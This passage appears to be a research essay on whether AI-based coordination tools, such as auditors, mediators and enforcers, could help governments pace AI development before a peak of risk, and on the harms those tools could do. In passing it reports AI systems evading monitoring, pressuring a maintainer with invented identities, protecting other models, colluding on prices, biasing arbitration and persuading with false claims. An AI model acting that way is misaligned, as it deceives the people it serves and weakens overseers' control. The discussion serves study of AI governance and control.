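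Finnveden and colleagues claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable, and they acknowledge that nobody has solved alignment. Voting removes only random errors, so it wouldn't help if every copy had the same flaw. An agreement to get through the most dangerous stage of AI development would need to last only years or decades, and a permanent one could lock in a bad choice.

The main difficulty for A and B is that the argument assumes the major powers have already handed over control. Until they do, each government controls the data centres that run its enforcer, and can switch the enforcer off, retrain it or replace it with a more obedient one. If B wanted to break the deal after two years, it could start by shutting down its enforcer.

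The governments could make such tampering obvious, for instance by requiring both to approve any change to the system. But a warning would come too late to help A, whose chance of winning a race would by then have fallen to 30%. To make B keep the deal, the enforcer would have to control something B needed and couldn't quickly replace. This might be a deposit abroad, or hack-proof AI chips that stop working without regular authorisation from both sides.

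An AI enforcer that governments couldn't switch off would bind them more tightly, but it would also be dangerous. Nobody can yet prove what a large model will do in a situation it hasn't encountered, and a model that passed every test might still act badly in a real crisis. Governments that gave such a model lasting power over themselves would risk the loss of control that the agreement was meant to prevent.

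A short conventional program would be safer. It could return B's deposit on a fixed date unless two separate auditors had reported a breach, and both sides could read every line of it in advance. It would still depend on the auditors to report accurately.

### Deposits and small steps without AI

Governments have used deposits to secure agreements without AI, even between enemies. In January 1981, Iran agreed to free 52 American hostages in a deal that included the return of frozen Iranian assets, but neither Iran nor the United States trusted the other enough to go first. The United States moved almost $8 billion into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, which released the money for the agreed payments once the hostages had left Iran. Another $1 billion went into an account to pay Americans who won claims against Iran at a new tribunal in The Hague. Iran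 promised to add money whenever that account fell below $500 million.

A deposit large enough to hold a country to an AI agreement might be hundreds of times larger, and both sides would have to trust whoever held it. That trust has probably become harder to establish since 2022, when Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. China could reasonably worry that it would lose a deposit in London or New York over an unrelated dispute.

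Small reciprocal steps don't need anyone to hold money. In September 1991, US President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons from deployment and asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. They had no treaty or inspections, but either side could have stopped if the other hadn't followed.

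Steps like these turn one large decision into many small ones. Suppose A and B play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and if either ever races, the other races in every later round. A government that breaks the deal gets 3 instead of 2 in that round, then 0 instead of 2 in every later one. Keeping the deal is therefore better for each government as long as the chance of another round is always above one in three.

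AI could make it more useful to divide an agreement into small steps. With faster monitoring and arbitration, two governments could agree to slow down for a month at a time instead of a year, so each would risk less by trusting the other. But this works only if no single step can decide the race. If a month's head start became enough to win, a government could break the deal without worrying about retaliation in later rounds. Governments that want to rely on small steps therefore need to begin while a month's lead still matters little.

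## Judging whether the tools would arrive before the peak

Coordination tools can do little about the most dangerous stage of AI development if governments adopt them after it. Cotton-Barratt puts this peak at mild to moderate superintelligence, so whether the tools could be in use in time depends on when AI reaches that level and how long institutions take to trust new tools.

### Why the peak might come at mild superintelligence

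Cotton-Barratt thinks the required tax is low for systems about as capable as people, because they would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. Such a system might try to gain power through a crime syndicate, but it would have to compete with criminals who also use AI. It might try to run its own leading AI lab, but it would need to steal an enormous amount of computing power and keep a large organisation secret. Or it might stay inside an existing lab and quietly steer the work. Because the lab would still control the chips and the buildings, the system would need to know far more about the lab than the lab knew about it, and the lab could make that difficult by looking for such behaviour.

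He expects the required tax to be low again by the time of strong superintelligence. He argues that there is surely some way to build a mind that does useful, safe thinking. The first versions may need constant supervision, but later research should find designs that need less. Moderately superintelligent systems would do much of that research, and developers would by then have had plenty of practice at aligning dangerous systems.

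AI might automate some kinds of research much better than others in the period after people stop doing most of the work and before AI is strongly superintelligent. It could then be superhuman at capabilities research and mediocre at safety research, which would raise the required safety tax. Before that period, every field advances at roughly human speed and none gets very far ahead. After it, AI could probably automate any field, so progress would depend on how people divided the computing power.

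Cotton-Barratt expects the imbalance to favour capabilities, though it could also favour safety. His reasons are partly that capabilities are easier to measure and partly that safety research may take philosophical judgment about which directions are safe. In a later essay, Carlsmith expects AI to do well at alignment research that resembles ordinary experimental science. He is more worried about conceptual work, where the main way to test an idea is for people to think about it. He adds that poor evaluation would also slow the automation of capabilities research, so developers have a commercial reason to improve evaluation.

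Cotton-Barratt's remaining argument is that by the time of strong superintelligence, people will share a clearer understanding of the danger and will find it easier to agree on a high tax. This would raise the feasible tax without lowering the required one. It is therefore a reason to expect risk to fall after the middle period, but it doesn't help establish when the required tax peaks.

### Why the peak might come earlier or later

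Cotton-Barratt relied on labs noticing a system that misbehaved inside them. Events in 2026 made the early stage look less safe than he assumed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to accounts of two tests. In one, the evaluator METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. In the other, run by the UK AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. A lab therefore can't count on knowing what its agents are doing, though neither test showed that a system of roughly human ability could take over the world.

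AI abilities are also uneven. Systems that find cryptographic weaknesses experts had missed are arguably already superhuman at that task, regardless of how good they are at strategic planning. If hacking alone is enough to cause a catastrophe, the peak could come before AI surpasses people at research in general.

The peak could also come later. A new way of building AI could make existing safety methods obsolete and produce a second peak, though Cotton-Barratt thinks some general lessons would survive. Carlsmith describes a stage at which AI systems could disempower humanity and people depend on them choosing not to. He thinks that dependence becomes more dangerous as the systems gain more ways to take power and need fewer accomplices. If each advance gave them new ways to take power, the required safety tax could keep rising well past moderate superintelligence.

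A coordination tool would need to be ready before the peak, because the heaviest new spending comes as the peak approaches and safety research takes time to finish. An agreement that took effect at the peak would come too late to fund most of the work.

### How fast AI research was moving in late 2026

The most direct evidence about the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

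According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's main benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the increase was 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

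Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have been the part most relevant to a safety tax. Without it, METR's work shows that capabilities research sped up but not whether safety research kept pace, and the required tax depends on the ratio between them.

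METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its separate threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

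Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for the pace of AI progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the pace of new methods without more compute for experiments takes nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that researchers now need to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

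Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces better AI. Other dates are a little later. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which AI nearly fully automates the company's research by the end of 2027. OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网.

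OpenAI's data also show an acceleration. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it for particular tasks. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

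*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the steep fall. It argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the fall is partly OpenAI catching up, and it may not last. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) also notes Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI's admission that it tested on only a small amount of text.

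Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. A speedup like that might happen only once, so a forecast that extends the faster trend could place the peak too early.

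A test of original research gave the most cautious result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI systems to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one they had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method. The result suggests that AI was still far better at carrying out research than at coming up with ideas, though the test covered only one method. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, so a lab might not recognise when the climb towards the peak begins.

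Some employees at AI companies think the peak has already started. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. If they are right, those models already require more investment in safety than the companies have made. Anonymous opinions can't establish that, but these employees know things that METR could not publish.

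### The timing test

None of this evidence gives a date for the peak. If AI comes close to automating its own research in late 2027 or early 2028, mild to moderate superintelligence might follow some months later. A peak in late 2028, 24 months from now, is therefore a reasonable working assumption, though a year earlier or later would not be surprising.

The adoption lag is the time between a tool being technically able to do a job and the relevant institutions relying on it. It has two parts. People first have to show that the tool is reliable and secure, which is assurance. Institutions then have to approve it, set it up and start to act on its results, which is adoption. The tool's margin is therefore:

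months to the peak − months to capability − months to assurance − months to adoption

Suppose two governments want an AI auditor to verify each other's safety spending, and the peak is 24 months away. The auditor would be capable enough in 6 months, assurance would then take 12 months, and adoption another 12. The margin is 24 − (6 + 12 + 12) = −6 months, so the auditor would arrive six months after the peak.

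Suppose labs pace development so that AI progresses 30% more slowly. The peak moves from 24 months to 24/0.7, or about 34.3 months. The auditor's abilities also depend on AI progress, so capability takes 6/0.7, or about 8.6 months. Assurance and adoption still take 24 months because they depend on testers and officials. The margin is now 34.3 − 8.6 − 24, so the auditor arrives about 1.7 months before the peak.

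A slowdown helps because it stretches the 18 months between the tool becoming capable and the peak. Those 18 months have to grow to 24, so any slowdown smaller than 25% leaves the auditor late. Small changes to the other numbers also reverse the result:

| Assumptions | Calculation in months | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 24 − 6 − 12 − 12 | 6 months late |
| Progress 30% slower | 34.3 − 8.6 − 12 − 12 | 1.7 months early |
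| Progress 20% slower | 30 − 7.5 − 12 − 12 | 1.5 months late |
| 30% slower, but adoption takes 15 months | 34.3 − 8.6 − 12 − 15 | 1.3 months late |
| 30% slower, but the peak was only 21 months away | 30 − 8.6 − 12 − 12 | 2.6 months late |
| Original pace, but testers finish 7 months of assurance before the tool is ready | 24 − 6 − 5 − 12 | 1 month early |
| Progress twice as fast | 12 − 3 − 12 − 12 | 15 months late |

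Nobody can forecast any of these quantities to within three months, so a government can't use the test to determine whether the auditor will arrive in time. The test is more useful for comparing actions. For example, starting assurance early gains about as much time as slowing the whole industry by 30%, and it doesn't require anyone's consent.

Tools that arrive before the peak may still arrive too late. If the safety research that an agreement pays for takes a year to produce anything, the margin has to be at least 12 months, and every case in the table fails. But the requirement might stay high for several years after the peak, and a tool that arrived six months late could still help for most of that time.

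### When a slowdown is most useful

Carlsmith describes a window in which frontier AI systems are capable enough to "radically improve" safety research, risk evaluation and restraint, but the precautions around them still prevent them from taking over. He thinks this is an especially good time to slow down, because AI could do valuable work in the extra months.

The timing test supports him. Suppose the labs can completely pause AI progress once, for six months. If they pause now, they delay both the auditor's capability and the peak by six months, so the auditor is still six months late. If they wait until the auditor is capable and then pause, they delay only the peak, so the margin becomes 30 − 6 − 24 = 0 and the auditor is just in time.

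But there may be no window, because AI might become able to disempower humanity before it becomes much help. Progress might also be so fast that the window lasts only weeks. Or labs might have capable systems and fail to get good safety work out of them, either because people can't tell good work from bad or because the systems sabotage it. Carlsmith also worries that the abilities useful for safety will arrive much later than those that speed up capabilities research. He does think better precautions would keep the window open longer.

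AI may become useful for coordination earlier than for alignment research. Carlsmith raises the possibility that less capable AI is enough to help people coordinate, and the evidence on forecasting and mediation fits that. AI systems already match professional forecasters on short-term questions and can draft terms that both sides prefer, but they have not invented a training method as good as the one in Owen and Bye's test. Governments could therefore get practical help with an agreement while AI was still mediocre at safety research.

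Saving all restraint for the window would be risky. Carlsmith notes that early efforts can make later ones easier by giving people practice, building institutions and changing which policies seem possible. He also thinks people should be sceptical of a plan to race towards the brink and brake at the last second. An early pause gains nothing in the test only because we assumed that nobody uses the time. If testers and diplomats spent those six months on assurance and adoption, the auditor would be ready in time.

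### How long governments take to trust a new method

The 12 months for adoption may be optimistic, to judge by how long governments have taken to put new arrangements into use.

| Arrangement | Starting point | In use or in force | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors under the US-Soviet missile treaty | Signed December 1987 | July 1988 | 7 months |
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | August 1963 | 10 months |
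| X-ray scanner for missile containers at Votkinsk | Same treaty, December 1987 | Early 1990 | About 2 years |
| AI chatbots for the whole US Defense Department | Launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 | December 2025 | 3 years |
| Stronger rules for nuclear inspections | Discovery of Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | Model agreement in 1997 | 6 years |
| US-Soviet limit on the size of underground nuclear tests | Signed July 1974 | December 1990 | 16 years |

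The lags aren't strictly comparable because they have different starting points, but the quick cases relied on simple, existing technology. The hotline used teleprinters, and the missile inspectors used notebooks and tape measures. At Votkinsk, the inspectors were in place within seven months, while the scanner meant to help them took about two years. The Pentagon needed three years to offer all its staff an existing type of chatbot, even though it didn't need a rival's agreement.

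The limit on underground tests is the most discouraging example. The two countries agreed on it in 1974, but American doubts about measuring Soviet explosions helped delay ratification. In 1988, each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. An AI auditor would raise similar doubts, and it is much harder to examine than a seismograph.

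Harack and colleagues estimate five years for verifying rules about data centres. If assurance and adoption together took that long, AI progress would have to slow by 70% for the auditor to arrive in time.

Some of that time goes to testing, which AI can shorten. To be 95% confident that an auditor raises a false alarm in fewer than one in a thousand honest cases, testers need about 3,000 honest cases without a false alarm. Ten labs audited quarterly would take 75 years to provide that many. Testers could instead generate thousands of realistic company records and run the audits in parallel within days. Governments would still have to believe that the invented records resembled real ones, and that nobody had trained the auditor to behave well only in tests. They would probably gain that confidence by first using the auditor on something unimportant, which takes calendar time.

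### Needing an agreement to build the tools for an agreement

A more basic problem with the 30% slowdown is that rivals would have to coordinate to achieve it. If they could already coordinate, they would have less need of the tool, and if they couldn't, they wouldn't have the time needed to build it.

Without a slowdown, the auditor is ready in month 30. If the labs slow down by 30% starting in month 10, the 14 months of progress left before the peak take 20 months, so the peak also arrives in month 30. If they start any later, the peak arrives before the auditor is ready. For the auditor to be useful, the labs therefore have to start slowing down at least 20 months before it can verify that they are doing so.

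That first slowdown has to depend on something other than these tools. A lab with a comfortable lead could slow down alone, or a government could pass a law requiring its own companies to slow down. Two governments could limit training compute and send human inspectors, without waiting for an AI auditor.

Under Pachocki's proposal, one candidate for a modest early deal, labs would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures. Each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Anthropic's chief scientist replied with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wants to collaborate on shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Two of these, in Lorica's summary, are that labs could put more effort into reinforcement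 learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better training methods. If labs recovered half of a 30% slowdown in this way, progress would slow by only 15% and the auditor would be almost three months late.

A weak deal can lead to a stronger one. Suppose the labs slow down by just 10% now, using checks that already exist, and after a year a tool simpler than the auditor gives them enough confidence to slow down by 40%. The peak then moves to month 34, and the auditor is ready in about month 31. The auditor would have been too late if the labs had kept to the 10% slowdown, or if they had waited until month 20 to slow down by 40%.

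Rivals can therefore escape the circularity if each deal is small enough to rest on the tools they have at the time, but not if the first useful deal is a large one. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some reason to worry about that, because rivals who find that they are close may cut safety drastically, and a 10% slowdown might not last once they know.

### What could bring the tools in on time

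The strongest reason for optimism is that many useful tools are simpler than an auditor between hostile states. Forecasting systems and mediators need no further advance in AI. If a forecasting system took six months to test and governments took another 12 to adopt it, it would be in regular use six months before the assumed peak. Labs in the same country could also adopt an auditor faster than governments could, since they share courts, already use similar software, and can try it on low-stakes promises. But such tools have more limited uses. A shared forecast might lead two governments to negotiate, but neither could use it to check whether the other was cheating.

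Faster AI progress is a weaker reason to expect the tools before the peak than it looks, because it also brings the peak closer. AI can write an auditor's software and design its tests, but if everything in the original case happened twice as fast, including the work of officials, the auditor would still be late, by three months instead of six. Speed helps only if it shortens assurance and adoption by more than it shortens the time to the peak. With the peak 12 months away and the auditor capable in 3, the remaining steps would have to take 9 months instead of the original 24. AI might shorten the testing that much, but it is hard to see how it could do the same for a government's decision to rely on the result.

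A crisis might speed up adoption. The Cuban missile crisis led the United States and the Soviet Union to set up a hotline within a year, although people had suggested one before. In 2026, AI agents' attacks on outside systems helped produce a public call for a slowdown, and then an accord whose signatories had about three months to hire auditors. A crisis speeds up adoption most if someone has already built and tested the tool, since frightened officials will use what exists. But a crisis can end talks. In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit meant to discuss a nuclear test ban collapsed two weeks later. An AI incident that one government blamed on another could have the same effect. The first crisis large enough to change minds might also come too close to the peak to help.

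The market will not reliably speed up the development of these tools. *AI tools for existential security* estimates that deliberate work to speed up an application might gain only weeks or months if the application is commercially attractive, but many months or even years if it is not. A treaty auditor has at most a few dozen customers, so deliberate work could probably make it arrive much sooner.

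Because the date of the peak is so uncertain, it makes more sense to ask how much each month saved improves a tool's chances than whether the tool will be on time. Suppose the peak is equally likely to come at any time between 12 and 48 months from now. An auditor ready in month 30 has a 50% chance of arriving before the peak, and one ready in month 24 has a 67% chance. Each month saved adds almost three percentage points, whether developers save it on the software, on testing or on persuading officials to try the auditor. In the example, most of the delay, and so most of the time that could be saved, comes after the software works.

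## Checking whether better coordination tools would do harm

A coordination tool that arrives before the peak could still make things worse. A system that can find terms two governments will accept can also help two companies fix prices. The tool might also favour one side without either side noticing, or persuade officials to sign something they would reject if they understood it.

### Mediators and auditors that take sides

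A mediator can be biased without giving either government false information. In a negotiation over 20 issues, thousands of packages may suit both governments about equally well, and the mediator could keep proposing the ones that also suit its developer. Neither government would know about the packages it hadn't been shown.

The bias could also come from the AI itself. A pacing agreement affects how closely people monitor AI systems and when they shut them down, so a misaligned AI mediator would have a reason to propose weak inspections. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that every model tested sometimes acted to protect another model, although nobody had given it that goal. An AI auditor that did this might approve a dangerous model.

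The evidence on national bias is mixed. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven small models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes, such as one in which a country shot down a military aircraft that had crossed a border. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes how a model behaves. Most were close to neutral before it, but afterwards six of the seven had shifted in the direction associated with their maker's country or region. The odds of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 siding with China rose from roughly even to about 18 to 1. The French company Mistral's model sided with France only when questioned in French, but this result is less certain because the model often avoided choosing. If larger models behave this way, an AI mediator could give two governments different answers to the same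 question.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) found no such loyalty. It tested whether 12 American and 12 Chinese models would help people gain power or take it from others, and varied the nationalities involved. Both groups of models were more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. The differences were small, at most 1.7 percentage points in refusal rates for the main comparison. Bladon and Bent's test is more relevant to arbitration because their models had to choose which country was justified, not just whether to refuse a request. But those models were much weaker than anything a government would use. Governments would have to test the exact model they planned to rely on, in both languages.

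AI judges also tend to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 real questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The researchers had hidden which model wrote each answer, and revealing this slightly reduced the bias, so anonymous drafts are not a solution.

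The favouritism extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), no model judged its own answers, but judges still supported answers from their own model family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. Familiarity may explain much of this, because judges found each word of same-family answers about twice as predictable. If an American delegate and the mediator were models from the same family, American drafts could gain a small advantage on every clause.

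Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. That helps, but whoever chooses the panel can still affect the outcome. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a balanced panel's membership altered 18.5% of the outcomes. Their judges, models from 2024, also chose a different winner 55% of the time when the two answers swapped places. Negotiators should therefore settle the panel's membership before talks begin and show it every pair of drafts in both orders. Even a balanced panel can't remove a bias that all its members share, and Martorell and colleagues' results suggest that American and Chinese models share some biases.

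### Consent won by persuasion

Developers would probably judge a mediator partly by how often people accept its proposals, which would reward it for being persuasive as well as for proposing good terms. AI is already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. AI moved their views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. Those debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

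Conversations with AI changed people's behavior as well as their opinions. In another of the experiments, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

AI seems to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. An official could therefore agree to a treaty because of false claims while feeling well informed.

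Persuasiveness also varies by developer. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

The best reason to doubt that this matters comes from a field experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some people's chatbots began arguing against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved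 it by 21. The hidden campaign had few chances to work, since 40% of its targets never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics.

Negotiators don't have that protection, because the subject of the deal comes up all day. A smaller test in the same project is closer to their situation. Velez and colleagues instructed a chatbot either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view, then paid participants to discuss social media with it. The favourable version changed attitudes about five times as much as the hidden campaign on basic income did, and 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

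Limiting how much a mediator can write would remove some of its advantage. Governments could also have the deal explained by a separate system that gains nothing if they sign. A waiting period would help too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A minister whom a mediator had talked into signing might regret it within a year, and the treaty would then be unlikely to last.

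### Cartels and coup plots

Companies that want to fix prices face much the same problems as labs that want to slow down together. They have to agree on terms, watch each other and make cheating unprofitable. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* showed that simple learning programs kept prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. They punished a price cut for a while and then gradually returned to cooperation.

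Language models need much less practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of AI agents to maximise a company's long-term profit, without mentioning collusion. The agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers replaced some of the agents' written reasoning with passages about avoiding price wars, prices rose further. An August 2026 update found similar results with GPT-5.2. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels, also without instructions to collude.

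These cartels can be fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a similar simulated market, using agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
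| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A gap in ability did not break the cartel, because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Using the same model may make collusion easier, according to a theoretical paper, *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026). How a company sets up its agents also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they saw their rivals' full price history and set a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their plans only occasionally moved towards competitive prices. A regulator that examined only the model and its instructions would miss this difference.

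Impatience, secrecy and a large number of competitors make cheating more attractive, whether companies have promised to keep prices high or to keep training runs small. Verification would give labs shared information about each other, which Keppo and colleagues found the sellers needed. So no technical feature can make a tool work for safety agreements but not for cartels. Protection against collusion has to come from rules about what the tool may discuss, such as limiting an auditor to a published list of safety questions and keeping a log that competition authorities can read.

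Confidential tools would also help small groups take power. Someone planning a coup has to find allies without alerting a loyal officer. If each officer has a 20% chance of reporting an approach, a plotter who approaches ten has an 89% chance of exposure. A matching service that revealed people's interest only to others who shared it would remove most of that risk. Forethought sees no easy solution for services that match people by what they privately want, because companies and states can use the data for surveillance if it is widely available, and criminals can collude if it is completely private.

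Developers can't rely on models to refuse to help people take power from others. Martorell and colleagues found that models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else, and 41.3% when the target was a whole society. The requests did not mention illegal methods, so helping was not always wrong, but models gave some help with more than half of the requests that targeted a whole society. A better safeguard would be to make a negotiation's existence public while keeping its details secret, which two governments could accept but a group planning a coup could not.

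### Extortion and choices that nobody can undo

Tools that make promises believable can also make threats believable. *AI tools for existential security* warns that such tools could lead to a race to extort opponents with credible threats of harm.

Suppose a race would leave each of two governments 40 points worse off than an agreed slowdown. One government could install a program that starts racing automatically unless the other hands over something worth 30 points. Without the program, the threat would not be credible, because carrying it out would hurt the government that made it. With the program, the other government does better to give in. But if both install one, neither gives in and they race. If neither can see what the other is doing and both reason alike, each installs the program with a probability of 75%. The chance of a race is then 56%, and each government expects to lose 22.5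 points. Without this technology, both would have kept the slowdown and lost nothing.

A treaty could allow only programs that cooperate with anyone who keeps to the agreed terms. That would rule out this program, which also demands a payment. But a government could build its threat into software that the treaty didn't cover, so the rule would protect only against tools that both sides could inspect.

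A tool could also make a bad decision permanent. Two governments might fix the safety tax at 20%, then learn that the peak requires 40%. Or they might ban a line of research that later turns out to be the best way to make AI safe. *AI tools for existential security* raises the concern that humanity could lock in choices like these before it is wise enough to make them.

Expiry dates reduce this danger, but an agreement that is too easy to leave doesn't help with the commitment problem. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a reasonable compromise. It took effect in 1970, and after 25 years its members had to decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent. A country can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. An AI agreement might need a longer notice period, with the limits still in force, so that a government can't get a head start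 by leaving.

### When one side has better tools

People with a weaker AI delegate can get worse terms without noticing, as Anthropic's trial markets showed. Buyers paid an average of $24.18 when they had the weaker model and the seller had the stronger one, compared with $18.63 when both had the stronger model. Tougher instructions made no significant difference, so a government probably couldn't make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain harder.

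A government that does realise it is at a disadvantage may refuse to take part. In the earlier example, a good trade gave each lab 70 points, and no agreement gave each 55. If Lab B feared that Lab A's better delegate would win 20 of its points, it would expect only 50 and refuse to negotiate. Each lab would then miss out on the 15 extra points it would have gained from an even-handed deal.

Giving both sides the same model would fix this imbalance but create another. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A company that supplied every delegate in a negotiation about AI companies would have great influence over the result. Each side could instead choose its own model, and the two sides could use part of the talks to test the models against each other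 on invented disputes. If one model consistently did better, the side with the weaker model would at least know before signing.

Countries without frontier labs might be left out of the talks entirely, although they would share the danger. Forethought expects that, by default, expensive tools will help wealthy actors more and society-wide coordination will lag behind. It thinks governments and philanthropists may have to pay for some of the tools that benefit everyone.

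### False assurance and races that move elsewhere

An agreement that doesn't work can be worse than none if people relax because of it. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built up a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The convention had no inspections, so its members had little reason to be confident that others were complying. If an AI auditor checked compliance, members could become more confident than the auditor's reliability justified.

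Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and believes that its auditor catches 90% of cheats. After a clean report, it should lower its estimate to about 2%. But if the rival has found a disguise that gets past the auditor 95% of the time, the chance of cheating is still about 19%. The government, still believing the 2% estimate, might cut its own safety spending or stop looking for hidden data centres because of a report that contained almost no information.

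The best protection against this is to hire people to cheat and measure how often the auditor catches them. If these inspectors secretly planted 50 violations a year and the auditor found 20, both governments would know not to rely on the auditor alone. The measured rate would still apply only to the tricks the inspectors had thought of.

A deal that works can also shift competition to something it doesn't limit. In 1922, the main naval powers agreed to limit their battleships. They capped the size of cruisers, a smaller type of warship, but not their number. The countries then began competing to build cruisers instead. In Gan's model, labs responded to a higher safety tax by moving computing power from customers to research. A limit on the size of training runs could leave labs with spare chips, which they might use to run thousands of automated researchers. To prevent this, the limit would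 have to cover all the computing power a lab uses for research, which labs would find much harder to accept.

### The case for building them anyway

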